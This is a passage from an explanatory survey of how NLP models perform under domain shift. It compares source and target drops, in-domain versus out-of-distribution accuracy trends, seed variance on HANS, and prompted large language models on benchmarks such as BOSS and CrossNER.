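Moving the film classifier to tweets gives a source drop of 18 points, from 92 to 74, but a target drop of only 1, because a classifier trained on tweets scores 75. Judged by the source drop alone, the film classifier would seem to generalise badly. Paying people to label tweets would bring very little, so the money would be better spent on a stronger model or a check of the test labels. The film classifier still gets about a quarter of the tweets wrong, which may be too many for a user whatever the cause.

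Moving the tweet classifier to film reviews gives a source drop of 1 point and a target drop of 18. The source drop is small only because film reviews are easier to classify. Training on labelled film reviews would add 18 points. A researcher who measured only the source drop could mistake the classifier for a robust one and miss this reason to collect target data.

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark of seven tasks on which they could compute both drops. They tested 21 models, some fine-tuned and others prompted with a few examples, across more than 14,000 domain shifts. For most tasks, the fine-tuned models had both a source drop and a target drop in over half of the shifts. In half of the tasks, however, some shifts had a source drop and no target drop. The researchers conclude that moving to a harder domain can often explain a large source drop.

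Bassignana and colleagues tested each CrossRE model on all six domains, so their scores allow the same check on a small scale. Of the 30 pairs with different source and target domains, 25 have both drops, four have only a source drop and one has neither. The model trained on music scored 9.8 points lower on natural science than on music, but still slightly higher than the model trained on natural science. When the natural science model was tested on music, the source drop was 1.4 points and the target drop was 11.9.

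Averages hide these differences. If every domain serves as both source and target, each in-domain score counts equally towards both averages, so the mean source drop and the mean target drop are equal. In CrossRE, both are 6.6 points. The two means can differ in a suite with one training set and a few selected targets. BOSS keeps the test sets with the largest source drops, so it tends to include datasets that are hard for any model as well as those to which its models transfer badly.

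### Choosing the comparison

A target drop depends heavily on the reference model. The CrossRE model trained on natural science scored only 8.6 on its own domain, so a model trained on another domain could match it and still perform poorly. A fair reference model needs enough target-domain data to learn the task. Gao and colleagues partly addressed this by adding 1,000 biomedical sentences to the training data, although their model still trained mostly on Wikipedia.

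The reference can also have an unfair advantage. *Cross-Domain Tracker Adaptation Without Target-Domain Labels via Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives a recent example from video, using programs that follow people from frame to frame and have settings that need tuning. On MOT20, a collection of crowded scenes, settings tuned on a different collection gave an average tracking score of 0.267. Settings tuned on MOT20 gave 0.338, and settings tuned for each video separately, using its correct answers, gave 0.357. The target drop is 0.071 against the first reference and 0.090 against the second. A language researcher who tuned the reference model on the test examples would exaggerate the target drop in the same way.

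Even with a good reference, the target drop can't separate all the possible causes of a low score. Testing people on the same examples helps with some of the rest:

| Cause of the low score | Source drop | Target drop | Drop in people's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model transfers badly | large | large | none |
| The text is harder | large | small | large if people find it hard too |
| More of the test labels are wrong | large | small | large |
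| The labelling rule is different | large | large | large if people follow the source rule |

A model trained on the target domain also learns that domain's annotation conventions, so differences in annotation rules between domains increase the target drop, just as poor transfer does.

### Models and people on the same questions

Miller and colleagues made this comparison with their new SQuAD-style questions. They answered the questions themselves, after practising on 500 training questions and comparing their answers with the correct ones. Crowdworkers would have been a weak baseline, because they get no feedback and may not know how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes.

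On the original questions, they scored exactly as well as XLNet, the best model in the study, so the two started level:

| F1 | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia questions | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123, a variant | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF, an older network | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

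XLNet lost 13.4 points on Amazon reviews and people lost 3.0. Little of the people's loss can be put down to the reviews, because they had already lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia questions. They scored only 0.3 points lower on Amazon than on those questions, a difference well within what chance could produce on about 1,000 questions, while XLNet scored 10.6 points lower. On average, the models lost 3.7 points more than people did on the *New York Times*, 11.1 more on Reddit and 14.4 more on Amazon.

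People scored 92.1 on the Amazon questions, so a score at least that high is attainable. XLNet scored 10.4 points lower, and unanswerable questions or faulty reference answers can't explain that gap.

The new sets might still contain more questions of a kind that models find hard and people don't. To test this, Miller and colleagues sorted questions by the type of answer, by how much the grammar of the question differs from that of the answer sentence, and by the reasoning required. They then predicted each model's score on a new set from its scores on the different kinds of question in SQuAD. If $s_k$ is the model's score on questions of kind $k$ in SQuAD, and $w'_k$ is the share of such questions in the new set, the prediction is

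$$\hat{s} = \sum_k w'_k\, s_k.$$

This prediction would match the measured score if the mix of questions were the only thing that had changed. But changes in answer type and grammar explained a small part of the losses, and changes in reasoning explained almost none. For example, the share of questions that need world knowledge to connect their wording to the passage rose from 8% in SQuAD to 20% on Reddit and 19% on Amazon. A model that scored 50 points lower on such questions than on others would lose only five or six points from this change. The models must therefore also have done worse on questions of the same kind.

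Delphi, a model trained on SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets, did better on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained on SQuAD alone, though not as well as people. Many other models trained on the same extra data improved little or not at all. Delphi's result suggests that some of the shortfall was a failure to generalise that better training could fix.

People are not a neutral reference, however, because the researchers had presumably read plenty of product reviews before the experiment, whereas BERT's pretraining text consisted of books and Wikipedia. The researchers' steady scores show that the questions can be answered, but not that a reader who knew only Wikipedia could answer them.

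### Years of tuning on one test set

A score can also fall because years of tuning on one test set had made the old score too high. This bias, called adaptive overfitting, would cause a drop on any fresh data, even data from the same source.

Miller and colleagues found no evidence of overfitting to the test set on SQuAD. Such overfitting should be worst in the most recent models, and XLNet did lose more on the new Wikipedia questions (2.7 points) than the older BiDAF (0.7 points). But the researchers also lost 2.7 points when they answered the questions themselves, and their drop can't come from selecting models on the old test. The new questions are probably a little harder, or their reference answers are harder to match. Comparing old and new scores can also detect leakage. Three submitted models did suspiciously well on SQuAD's public development set compared with its hidden test set,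 and all three had trained on the development questions.

Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, tested whether scores on CoNLL-2003's Reuters articles from 1996 hold for recent news. Almost all the original test articles date from 5 to 7 December 1996, so they collected Reuters articles from the same three days in 2020. They labelled about the same amount of text, some 46,500 tokens, with the original four entity types and named the result CoNLL++.

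To check that they were following the old conventions, they relabelled articles from the 1996 test set, mixed in with the new ones. Their labels had an F1 of 95.5 against the originals, and the two annotators' labels had an F1 of 96.2 against each other. Differences in annotation are therefore unlikely to lower a model's score by more than a few points. The sets also differ in content, because 31% of the old test articles are sports results and similar lists, which contain more than half of the set's person and organisation names. Removing these articles did not change the findings.

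Liu and Ritter trained more than 20 models on the 1996 training set and tested each on both sets:

| Model | Pretraining text up to | F1 on 1996 news | F1 on 2020 news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 2014 | 91.00 | 72.57 | −18.43 |
| Flair | 2014 | 92.46 | 87.31 | −5.15 |
| BERT-Large | 2018 | 91.77 | 89.93 | −1.84 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-Base | 2020 | 91.04 | 90.22 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 2019 | 92.71 | 93.30 | +0.59 |
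| T5, 3 billion parameters | 2019 | 92.59 | 93.21 | +0.62 |
| LUKE | 2019 | 94.25 | 95.29 | +1.04 |

BiLSTM-CRF and XLM-RoBERTa were level on the 1996 articles, but almost 18 points apart on those from 2020. BiLSTM-CRF is a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions, and its only pretrained part is a table of word vectors. Its drop is unusually large even for its generation, since a closely related network lost only 5.9 points. RoBERTa reached 93 on the 2020 articles after fine-tuning on the same 1996 labels, so those articles can't be too hard or too badly labelled to allow a high score. Miller and colleagues made the same check using people instead of a better model.

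### Overfitting or the passage of time?

Liu and Ritter checked in two ways whether two decades of progress had come from overfitting to the 1996 test set. First, they compared gains on that set with gains on the 2020 set. Each extra point on the 1996 set went with an average of 2.7 extra points on the 2020 set, whereas overfitting should have made the gains smaller on new articles. Second, they pooled all the CoNLL-2003 articles and divided them again into training, development and test sets. Nearly all the models scored higher on the new test set, though overfitting to the old one should have made them score lower. BiLSTM-CRF, for example, rose from 91.0 to 93.3.

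The new split is less convincing than the comparison with 2020. The original training articles come from August 1996 and the test articles from December, so pooling and re-splitting them puts articles from the same weeks in both the training and test sets. Søgaard and colleagues found that random splits tend to give higher scores. The easier test could have hidden a small amount of overfitting, and Liu and Ritter acknowledge that their single new split might be an easy one.

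They attribute most of the losses to the age of the pretraining text. To test this, they pretrained two older systems, ELMo and Flair, again on a billion tokens of news from 2016 to 2019. The original versions had used news from about 2007 to 2011. The fine-tuning data stayed the same:

| System | 1996 news, old pretraining | 1996 news, recent pretraining | 2020 news, old pretraining | 2020 news, recent pretraining |
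|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 92.36 | 92.11 | 87.08 | 90.79 |
| Flair | 92.46 | 90.91 | 87.31 | 88.46 |

ELMo gained 3.7 points on the 2020 articles and lost almost nothing on the 1996 ones, which is good evidence that the age of its pretraining text had limited its performance. For Flair, more than half of the reduction in the gap came from a lower score on the 1996 articles.

The effect on RoBERTa was much smaller. Liu and Ritter created a version for each year from 2007 to 2019 by continuing its pretraining on that year's news, then fine-tuned each version on CoNLL-2003. More recent news tended to help, but scores on the 2020 articles ranged only from 92.7 to 93.3. RoBERTa had already scored 93.1 without the extra pretraining, so there was little lost performance to recover.

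Time can't fully explain the drop, because it also varies with model size when the pretraining text is fixed. All the versions of T5 learned from the same web text, collected in April 2019. The smallest, with 60 million parameters, lost 2.6 points on the 2020 articles. The losses shrank steadily as model size increased, and the largest version gained 0.6 points.

All these figures are source drops, since none of the taggers trained on labelled news from 2020. RoBERTa's small gain therefore doesn't rule out a target drop, because a tagger trained on the 2020 articles might score even higher if those articles are easier or their labels more consistent. Such a tagger would have the least room to improve on LUKE, whose score of 95.3 on the new articles is less than a point below the two annotators' agreement score of 96.2.

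## Does a better in-domain score predict a better cross-domain score?

In Liu and Ritter's tests, taggers that scored higher on the 1996 news generally did better on the 2020 news too. Such relations hold with surprising precision for some changes of domain. For others, the in-domain score predicts very little, or the model that scores higher in-domain does worse on the new text. A researcher therefore can't always rely on in-domain scores to choose a model for a new domain without labelling any target text.

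### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested on a large scale whether in-domain accuracy predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, though with images instead of text. They trained many models on one dataset, measured each model's accuracy on an in-domain test set and an OOD one, and plotted the two scores against each other. The experiments covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. The OOD sets included new photographs collected by the original dataset's procedure, satellite images from later years and animal pictures from cameras in new places.

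For most pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.5% of the variation in OOD accuracy ($R^2 = 0.995$) among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a reproduction of it. $R^2$ was 0.984 for the satellite images, but only 0.536 for wildlife models trained from scratch. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more in-domain data moved it along the line.

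The line is straight only after a transformation of both scores. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts as a bigger step than going from 50% to 51%. With slope $m$ and intercept $b$, the relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b.$$

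Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise. Suppose that the examples of two classes form two round clouds of points, and that in the new domain the distance between their centres changes by a factor $\alpha$ and their spread by a factor $\gamma$. The centres may also shift in a random direction. With many dimensions, linear classifiers then fall close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$ and intercept 0. One of their simulations has a slope of 0.7, which gives these accuracies:

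| In-domain accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 |

A model with the same score in both domains would lie on the diagonal of the plot, and this line runs below it. Because the line rises, models that score higher in-domain also score higher on the new data. But a score of 95% isn't enough to predict that the model will get 87.5% elsewhere, and the gap isn't a constant that one could subtract. The prediction also requires the line's slope and intercept, which researchers normally estimate by testing several models on labelled target data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) builds on the linear trend to predict OOD accuracy from how often pairs of models agree, which can be measured without labels.

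Ben-David and colleagues' bound doesn't predict this pattern. Under the bound, target error is predictable only when it is close to source error, but these out-of-distribution scores are predictable even though they are clearly lower than the in-domain scores.

*Accuracy on the Line* also reports shifts where in-domain and OOD accuracy have no clear linear relationship. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue images, and the OOD images come from a different hospital. Models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the OOD images. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. The paper leaves open which shifts produce a linear trend.

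### Question answering: one line for each kind of training

Miller and colleagues had already found such lines for text, between scores on SQuAD and on their new question sets. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to more than 350 models and 15 other datasets, including medical articles, film plots and school science questions. Average F1 on the other datasets rose with F1 on SQuAD, along a line that was nearly straight on a logit scale, which is similar to the probit. Almost all the models had a lower average F1 on the other datasets than on SQuAD.

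Fine-tuned models with different architectures followed the same line, and size had little effect on a model's distance from it. FreeLB, the most effective of the robustness methods that Yuan and colleagues tried on BOSS, didn't lift models noticeably above the line either. Researchers call a model's height above the line *effective robustness*, and use it to distinguish methods that help specifically on new data from those that raise both scores together.

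Prompted models followed a separate, higher line, so they did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points more on SQuAD than the best model prompted with examples, yet the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Ranking models by SQuAD score therefore works within one kind of training but can fail when the kinds are mixed. An average over 15 datasets can also hide test sets where the relation is quite different.

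### A line, a bend and a V

Yuan and colleagues examined each BOSS test set separately. To get models with a wide range of in-domain scores, they used three sizes of T5 (DeBERTa for NER) and varied the number of training examples, the length of training and the number of trainable parameters. The plots of cross-domain score against in-domain score had three main shapes.

For sentiment analysis, NER and two of the three toxicity sets, the cross-domain score rose linearly with the in-domain score. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models carried over what they learned about the task in the source domain. In NER, the line for CoNLL's news was closest to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal, and the line for WNUT's social media text was furthest. Most slopes were shallower than the diagonal, so the gap in points widened as models improved. The sentiment plots contain two lines, a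 shallow one mainly for the smallest T5 and a steeper one for the larger versions. The researchers also removed outlying points by hand to make the fits clearer, so the plots show less scatter than the full data.

For question answering, scores on the new datasets rose slowly at first as SQuAD scores improved, then much faster once the model was already good at SQuAD. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model first learns shortcuts that work only on SQuAD, and learns more about the task itself later in training.

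That may be right, but some of the bend could arise because BOSS plots raw scores. T5 scored 93 on SQuAD and 51 on AdvQA. A straight line through this point on the probit scale, with a slope of 1, predicts an AdvQA score of 7 for a model with 50 on SQuAD, and 27 for a model with 80. Going from 50 to 80 on SQuAD would then add 20 points on AdvQA, and going from 80 to 93 would add 24. On raw axes this looks like slow growth followed by a steep rise, even though nothing about the learning has changed. The choice of axes would also explain why Awadalla and colleagues could fit a straight line to SQuAD models.

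For natural language inference, the plots had a V shape, with accuracy on ANLI first falling and then recovering as accuracy on MNLI rose. Yuan and colleagues borrow an explanation from research on larger models, which sometimes get worse at a task before they get better. On this account, the data contain an easier "distractor task" alongside the true one, such as spotting word overlap. A moderately capable model learns the distractor and does worse on examples where it misleads, while a more capable model can ignore it.

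On ANLI, the whole V lies between about 28% and 38% accuracy, and random guessing among three labels gives about 33%. With 3,200 test examples, sampling error alone is about ±1.6 points, so the dip below guessing is probably real. But even the best models on the rising side had learned little that helped on ANLI. A dip is also expected on a test set written to make earlier models fail, because a new model that learns the same patterns will choose wrong answers more often than random guessing would.

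Accuracy on WANLI and ContractNLI also followed a V, over a wider range. On ContractNLI, label frequencies may explain part of it. Yuan and colleagues prompted T0 and a three-billion-parameter T5 without any examples, and both scored 46.29%, probably because they gave every contract the same answer. T5 fine-tuned on all of MNLI scored 37.06%, so a model can lose accuracy on this test just because it stops giving a frequent label every time.

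For AdvCivil, the third toxicity set, both lines sloped downwards, so models that did better on Civil Comments did worse on AdvCivil. Yuan and colleagues blame shortcuts, which AdvCivil's typos and distracting sentences would break. A simpler explanation may again be the mix of labels in each set. Without examples, T0 scored 10.60% on Civil Comments and 80.92% on AdvCivil. With only two labels, those scores suggest that T0 labelled almost everything toxic, and that most Civil Comments texts are benign while most AdvCivil texts are toxic. A model that labelled more texts benign would then gain on Civil Comments and lose on AdvCivil.

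### How a better model can do worse elsewhere

Downward slopes don't depend on odd test sets, however. The invented cue that is right for 95% of source examples and 60% of target examples can produce one. Suppose that a model starts with 90% accuracy where the cue is right and 80% where it is wrong. Further training makes it rely more on the cue, and the two figures become 98% and 50%:

| | Source score | Target score |
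|---|---|---|
| Before | 89.5% | 86.0% |
| After | 95.6% | 78.8% |

The in-domain score rises by 6.1 points, while the cross-domain score falls by 7.2. A researcher who chooses the version with the best in-domain score therefore gets worse performance in the target domain.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this trade-off in practice. On Camelyon17, they retrained the last layer of existing networks for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher in-domain accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. When they kept only the versions with ten passes and plotted all the networks together, the trade-off vanished. They think earlier studies missed it because those studies compared many architectures but too few stages of training. Inverse patterns also appeared,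 to different extents, on four of five other datasets, including the text dataset WildTime-arXiv.

Teney and colleagues link the relation between in-domain and cross-domain scores to the size of the shift. When the shift is mild, most of what helps in-domain also helps elsewhere, so the scores rise together, but under a severe shift, a cue that predicts the label in the source domain can mislead the model in the target domain. This account fits another group's published language results, in which Teney and colleagues found a clear inverse relation on three inference benchmarks designed to defeat shortcuts and a positive one on question-answering data with milder shifts.

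Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can also make the correlation between in-domain and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy negative. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on OOD error, which gives conditions on the noise and the irrelevant features under which the error must be large.

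### A hundred runs of the same model

The in-domain score may not determine the cross-domain score, even when the architecture, training data and length of training are fixed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the random initial weights of the small classifier on top and the random order of the training examples.

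On MNLI's development set, which was not used in training, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also made much the same mistakes. On average, two runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels, and all 100 runs mislabelled the same 526 of the 9,815 examples.

The runs then took HANS, the artificial test set in which word overlap is a misleading cue half the time. Where the cue gives the right answer, every run scored at least 93%. They came apart on sentence pairs whose hypothesis rearranges words from the premise and does not follow from it:

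| Premise and false conclusion | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor visited the lawyer", so "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| "The tourist by the manager saw the artists", so "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| "The actors saw the author who the judge advised", so "The author saw the judge" | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge", so "The athlete saw the judge" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
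| "The student was stopped by the doctor", so "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All five kinds | 5% | 55% | 28% |

Scores from different runs spanned only 1.2 points on MNLI but 50 points on HANS. Passive sentences were an exception, since no run got more than 4% of them right. That failure is typical of BERT trained on MNLI, whereas results on the other four kinds of sentence depended heavily on chance.

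BERT's 16% on the same category in the original HANS study is therefore one draw from a wide distribution. The standard deviation across runs was 12 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 17. If one run of architecture A beats one run of architecture B by 15 points on these sentences, chance could easily explain the gap. With ten runs of each and a similar spread, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 5 points.

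McCoy and colleagues think that many different parameter settings fit MNLI equally well, and that small random differences decide which one a training run reaches. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the runs that did relatively well on these sentences and the runs that relied on word overlap lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of parameter settings with low training loss, and moving from one basin to another means passing through settings with higher loss. More training on MNLI would then be unlikely to turn a model of one kind into the other. McCoy and colleagues suggest using models with stronger built-in preferences for particular generalisations, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

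This result is compatible with the strong linear fits for images. An $R^2$ near 1 across models that score from 30% to 95% shows that large differences between models carry over. It is weak evidence about models within a point of each other, which are usually the ones a researcher has to choose between.

### Does success on one new test set predict success on another?

If the in-domain score can't identify the models that generalise, a cross-domain score might. A model that does well on HANS would then probably do well on other unfamiliar data. Many papers tacitly assume this when they report results on a single OOD test set. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption.

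They fine-tuned four sizes of OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and three of OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion) on either MNLI or SNLI, then tested them on the other and on six more datasets. SciTail comes from science exams, RTE is a general entailment set and WNLI tests pronoun reference. HANS, ANLI and PAWS are adversarial, and PAWS is built from scrambled paraphrases. They removed all the "neutral" examples because datasets differ in how they apply that label. The model answered "Yes" for entailment and "No" otherwise, so guessing scores 50%.

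Each model trained on only 32, 64 or 128 examples, with three runs per setting. These are the average accuracies of the largest models with 128 examples, in percent:

| Test set | OPT 30B, trained on SNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on SNLI | OPT 30B, trained on MNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 96.1 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| MNLI or SNLI (the other one) | 86.0 | 84.1 | 86.8 | 81.8 |
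| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 | 50.7 | 68.2 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 | 48.6 | 66.9 |

OPT trained on SNLI transferred well to MNLI, scoring 86.0%, but did no better than guessing on PAWS, at 49.7%. The two models had nearly equal in-domain scores, yet OPT led by 16 points on SciTail and trailed by 20 on PAWS. If a paper used only one of these two test sets, the choice would determine which model appeared to generalise better.

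#### Taking out the in-domain score

Boglioni and colleagues examined whether a model's scores on two test sets rise and fall together during training. A plain correlation would be misleading because almost every score improves as the model learns the task. They therefore computed a partial correlation, which removes the variation in each score that the in-domain score can explain.

At each checkpoint $t$ (a saved version of the model during fine-tuning), they measured the in-domain score $s_t^{\text{ind}}$ and the score $s_t^{d}$ on each OOD set $d$. For each OOD set they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts its score from the in-domain score. The residual is the difference between the actual score and this prediction:

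$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}\big(s_t^{\text{ind}}\big).$$

A positive residual means that the model did better on $d$ than its in-domain score would suggest. The partial correlation of two test sets is the ordinary correlation of their residuals across the checkpoints:

$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}\big(\mathbf{e}^{d_1}, \mathbf{e}^{d_2}\big).$$

An invented example with four checkpoints and straight-line predictions shows how much this can change the picture:

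| In-domain score | Score on A | Predicted | Residual | Score on B | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 50 | 52 | −2 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 60 | 58 | +2 |
| 80 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 66 | 64 | +2 |
| 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 68 | 70 | −2 |

The scores on A and B both rise throughout, and their plain correlation is 0.81. But their partial correlation is −1, and whenever the model scores higher than expected on A, it scores lower than expected on B, and vice versa.

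In the real experiments, the relation between test sets followed no stable pattern. The same two sets could have a strongly positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations didn't become stronger in larger models, and training on MNLI instead of SNLI made no consistent difference. Replacing the smooth prediction curves with straight lines hardly changed the results. The relation between two test sets therefore seems to depend on the model and its training data as well as on the sets.

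#### How far the result reaches

The study covers a single task, because few others have enough OOD test sets. A model that has seen at most 128 examples may also behave differently from one trained on all of MNLI, and some of the models had barely learned the task. OLMo2 13B, for example, reached only 61.2% in-domain after training on 128 MNLI examples. Results also varied widely between runs. OLMo2 32B averaged 81.8% on SNLI, with a spread of 24.8 points around that average. Boglioni and colleagues add that their budget ruled out models much above 30 billion parameters, and that their checks for test examples in the pretraining data were mostly inconclusive.

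Some of the disorder in the partial correlations may reflect tests that were too hard for these models. If a model never learns anything useful for PAWS, its score fluctuates around 50%, the level of guessing, and the residuals are mostly noise, which has no stable correlation with anything. The partial correlations also compare checkpoints of one model, whereas the lines for images and question answering compare many models. The partial correlations therefore don't show that a model chosen for its score on one new domain will be a poor choice for the next. The reversal between SciTail and PAWS is more direct evidence of that risk.

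### What one OOD score can support

One OOD score is sound evidence of how one trained model performs on data like the test set. If OPT gets 49.7% on PAWS, it is unsuitable for judging whether sentences with scrambled word order are paraphrases, whatever it scores on MNLI. A claim about BERT or OPT in general, rather than one trained copy, needs results from several training runs. A claim that a model generalises well also requires tests on several target domains that differ in more than topic.

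Claims about a new training method should also be checked against the line. If the method raises the in-domain score and the OOD score rises by as much as the line predicts, the model is better, but any other way of gaining those in-domain points would probably have improved the OOD score just as much.

A small labelled sample from the target domain is usually a better guide to choosing a model for that domain than a high score on somebody else's OOD test. With 200 examples, the margin of error on accuracy is at most about ±7 points, which is too large to separate two models a point apart but small enough to reveal a 20-point difference like the one between OPT and OLMo2 on PAWS.

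## How do large language models do on these tests?

Nearly all the results discussed so far come from fine-tuned models. Since 2023, researchers have also run these tests on large language models that get only a prompt. Others have trained smaller models once on thousands of entity types, so that a user can add a new type by naming it. On CrossNER, both approaches now come close to or beat the best system of 2020. The scores are hard to compare, though, because the systems use very different amounts of labelled text from the target domain and the scoring rules vary.

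### Prompted models on BOSS

Yuan and colleagues tested five larger models on BOSS in 2023, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They gave it an instruction and a few examples from the source dataset, such as labelled Amazon reviews for all the sentiment tests. The table compares it with the small models that had trained on the full source data:

| Task | In-domain, fine-tuned | In-domain, prompted | Three OOD sets, fine-tuned | Three OOD sets, prompted |
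|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity detection | 87.2 | 78.2 | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| Natural language inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Named entity recognition | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

(The preprint has two sets of scores for the fine-tuned toxicity model. The prompted model's OOD lead is larger with the other set.)

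The fine-tuned models scored higher on all five in-domain tests, while the prompted model scored higher on nine of the 15 OOD tests. The prompted model scored lower on all three NER sets and on WANLI, NewsQA and Implicit Hate. Yuan and colleagues recommend fine-tuned models when there is enough in-domain training data, and prompted models for OOD text.

The test sets favour the prompted model, because the BOSS protocol selected datasets that were hard for the fine-tuned ones. Text-davinci-003 may have won partly because it makes different mistakes, the risk Bowman and Dahl warned about. A fairer test would include datasets the protocol rejected, such as IMDb, where the fine-tuned sentiment model scored 92.7.

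Examples from the target domain usually did not improve text-davinci-003's score. For ten of the OOD sets, Yuan and colleagues could replace the source examples in the prompt with examples from the test set's own training data. The model's score fell on seven of the ten, by at most four points. It rose on both question-answering sets, perhaps because the new examples showed how long the answers should be.

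The low NER scores may be due more to the output format than to the text. LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, scored below 1 on all four NER sets, and a three-billion-parameter T5 scored 0. After fine-tuning on Few-NERD, the same T5 scored 48.3 on CoNLL's news text and 56.6 on legal text. It could evidently learn to mark names, but it didn't do so in the required form when only prompted.

### GPT-4 and the effect of the prompt

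Ashok and Lipton designed PromptNER, also in 2023, to deal with this problem. Their prompt contains a definition that lists the entity types and rules out things like dates, along with two labelled sentences from the target domain. The model lists candidate phrases, marks each one true or false and gives a reason. In one sample answer, "bachelor's degree" is marked false because it is not a university, an award or any of the other types.

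With GPT-4, PromptNER had the highest score in three of CrossNER's five domains (politics, literature and music). The best earlier system, CP-NER, used 100 to 200 labelled sentences per domain, while PromptNER used 1% to 2% as many. Ashok and Lipton report an average gain of 3 points, which matches PromptNER's average lead in the three domains where it scored highest. Across all five, its average lead was 0.5 points, because it trailed by 1.6 points on AI and 4.2 on natural science.

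Even GPT-4's leads over CP-NER are uncertain. It scored 2.3 points higher on literature and 4.0 higher on music, but the standard deviations across its five runs were 6.2 and 5.1 points, respectively. Each run was supposed to use a random sample of 500 test sentences, but three of the five test sets have fewer than 500.

Ashok and Lipton also removed parts of the prompt to see how much each one mattered. These are GPT-4's F1 scores averaged over the five domains:

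| Prompt | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 74.9 |
| Without rejected candidates | 69.5 |
| Without reasons | 67.3 |
| Without the definition | 54.5 |
| Without the two examples | 52.7 |
| The two examples alone | 44.7 |

The same model scored 30 points higher with the complete prompt, using the same two examples. A low score for a prompted model may therefore be due to a poor prompt, and a single score isn't enough to determine what the model can do. The result without examples is also hard to interpret, because examples show the model both what to label and how to format its answer.

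Some of GPT-4's remaining errors may be acceptable answers. For each domain, Ashok and Lipton took 20 sentences where GPT-4's list of names differed from CrossNER's, and asked people which list was better without telling them the source of either. In politics, the annotators preferred GPT-4's list in 60% of cases and CrossNER's in 15%. In the other four domains, they preferred CrossNER's in 50% to 65% of cases. The survey didn't cover entity types, so it doesn't measure confusion between politicians and other people, and 20 sentences per domain is a small sample.

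### Two examples or several hundred?

Later systems pick different examples for each test sentence. Shiraishi, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Enhanced Named Entity Recognition*, searched each domain's training set for the sentences most similar to the test sentence and put 16 to 21 of them in a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the development sets, this raised F1 by 1.4 to 5.5 points over using the same randomly chosen examples for every sentence.

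On CoNLL-2003, the same method gained 11.7 points. The CoNLL-2003 training set has about 15,000 sentences, against 100 or 200 in each CrossNER domain, so a close match is easier to find. Retrieval can also use the many near-identical lines in Reuters articles, such as sports results. Even so, Gemini scored 86.1 on the test set, while RoBERTa reached 92.7 in Liu and Ritter's experiments after fine-tuning on the same training data.

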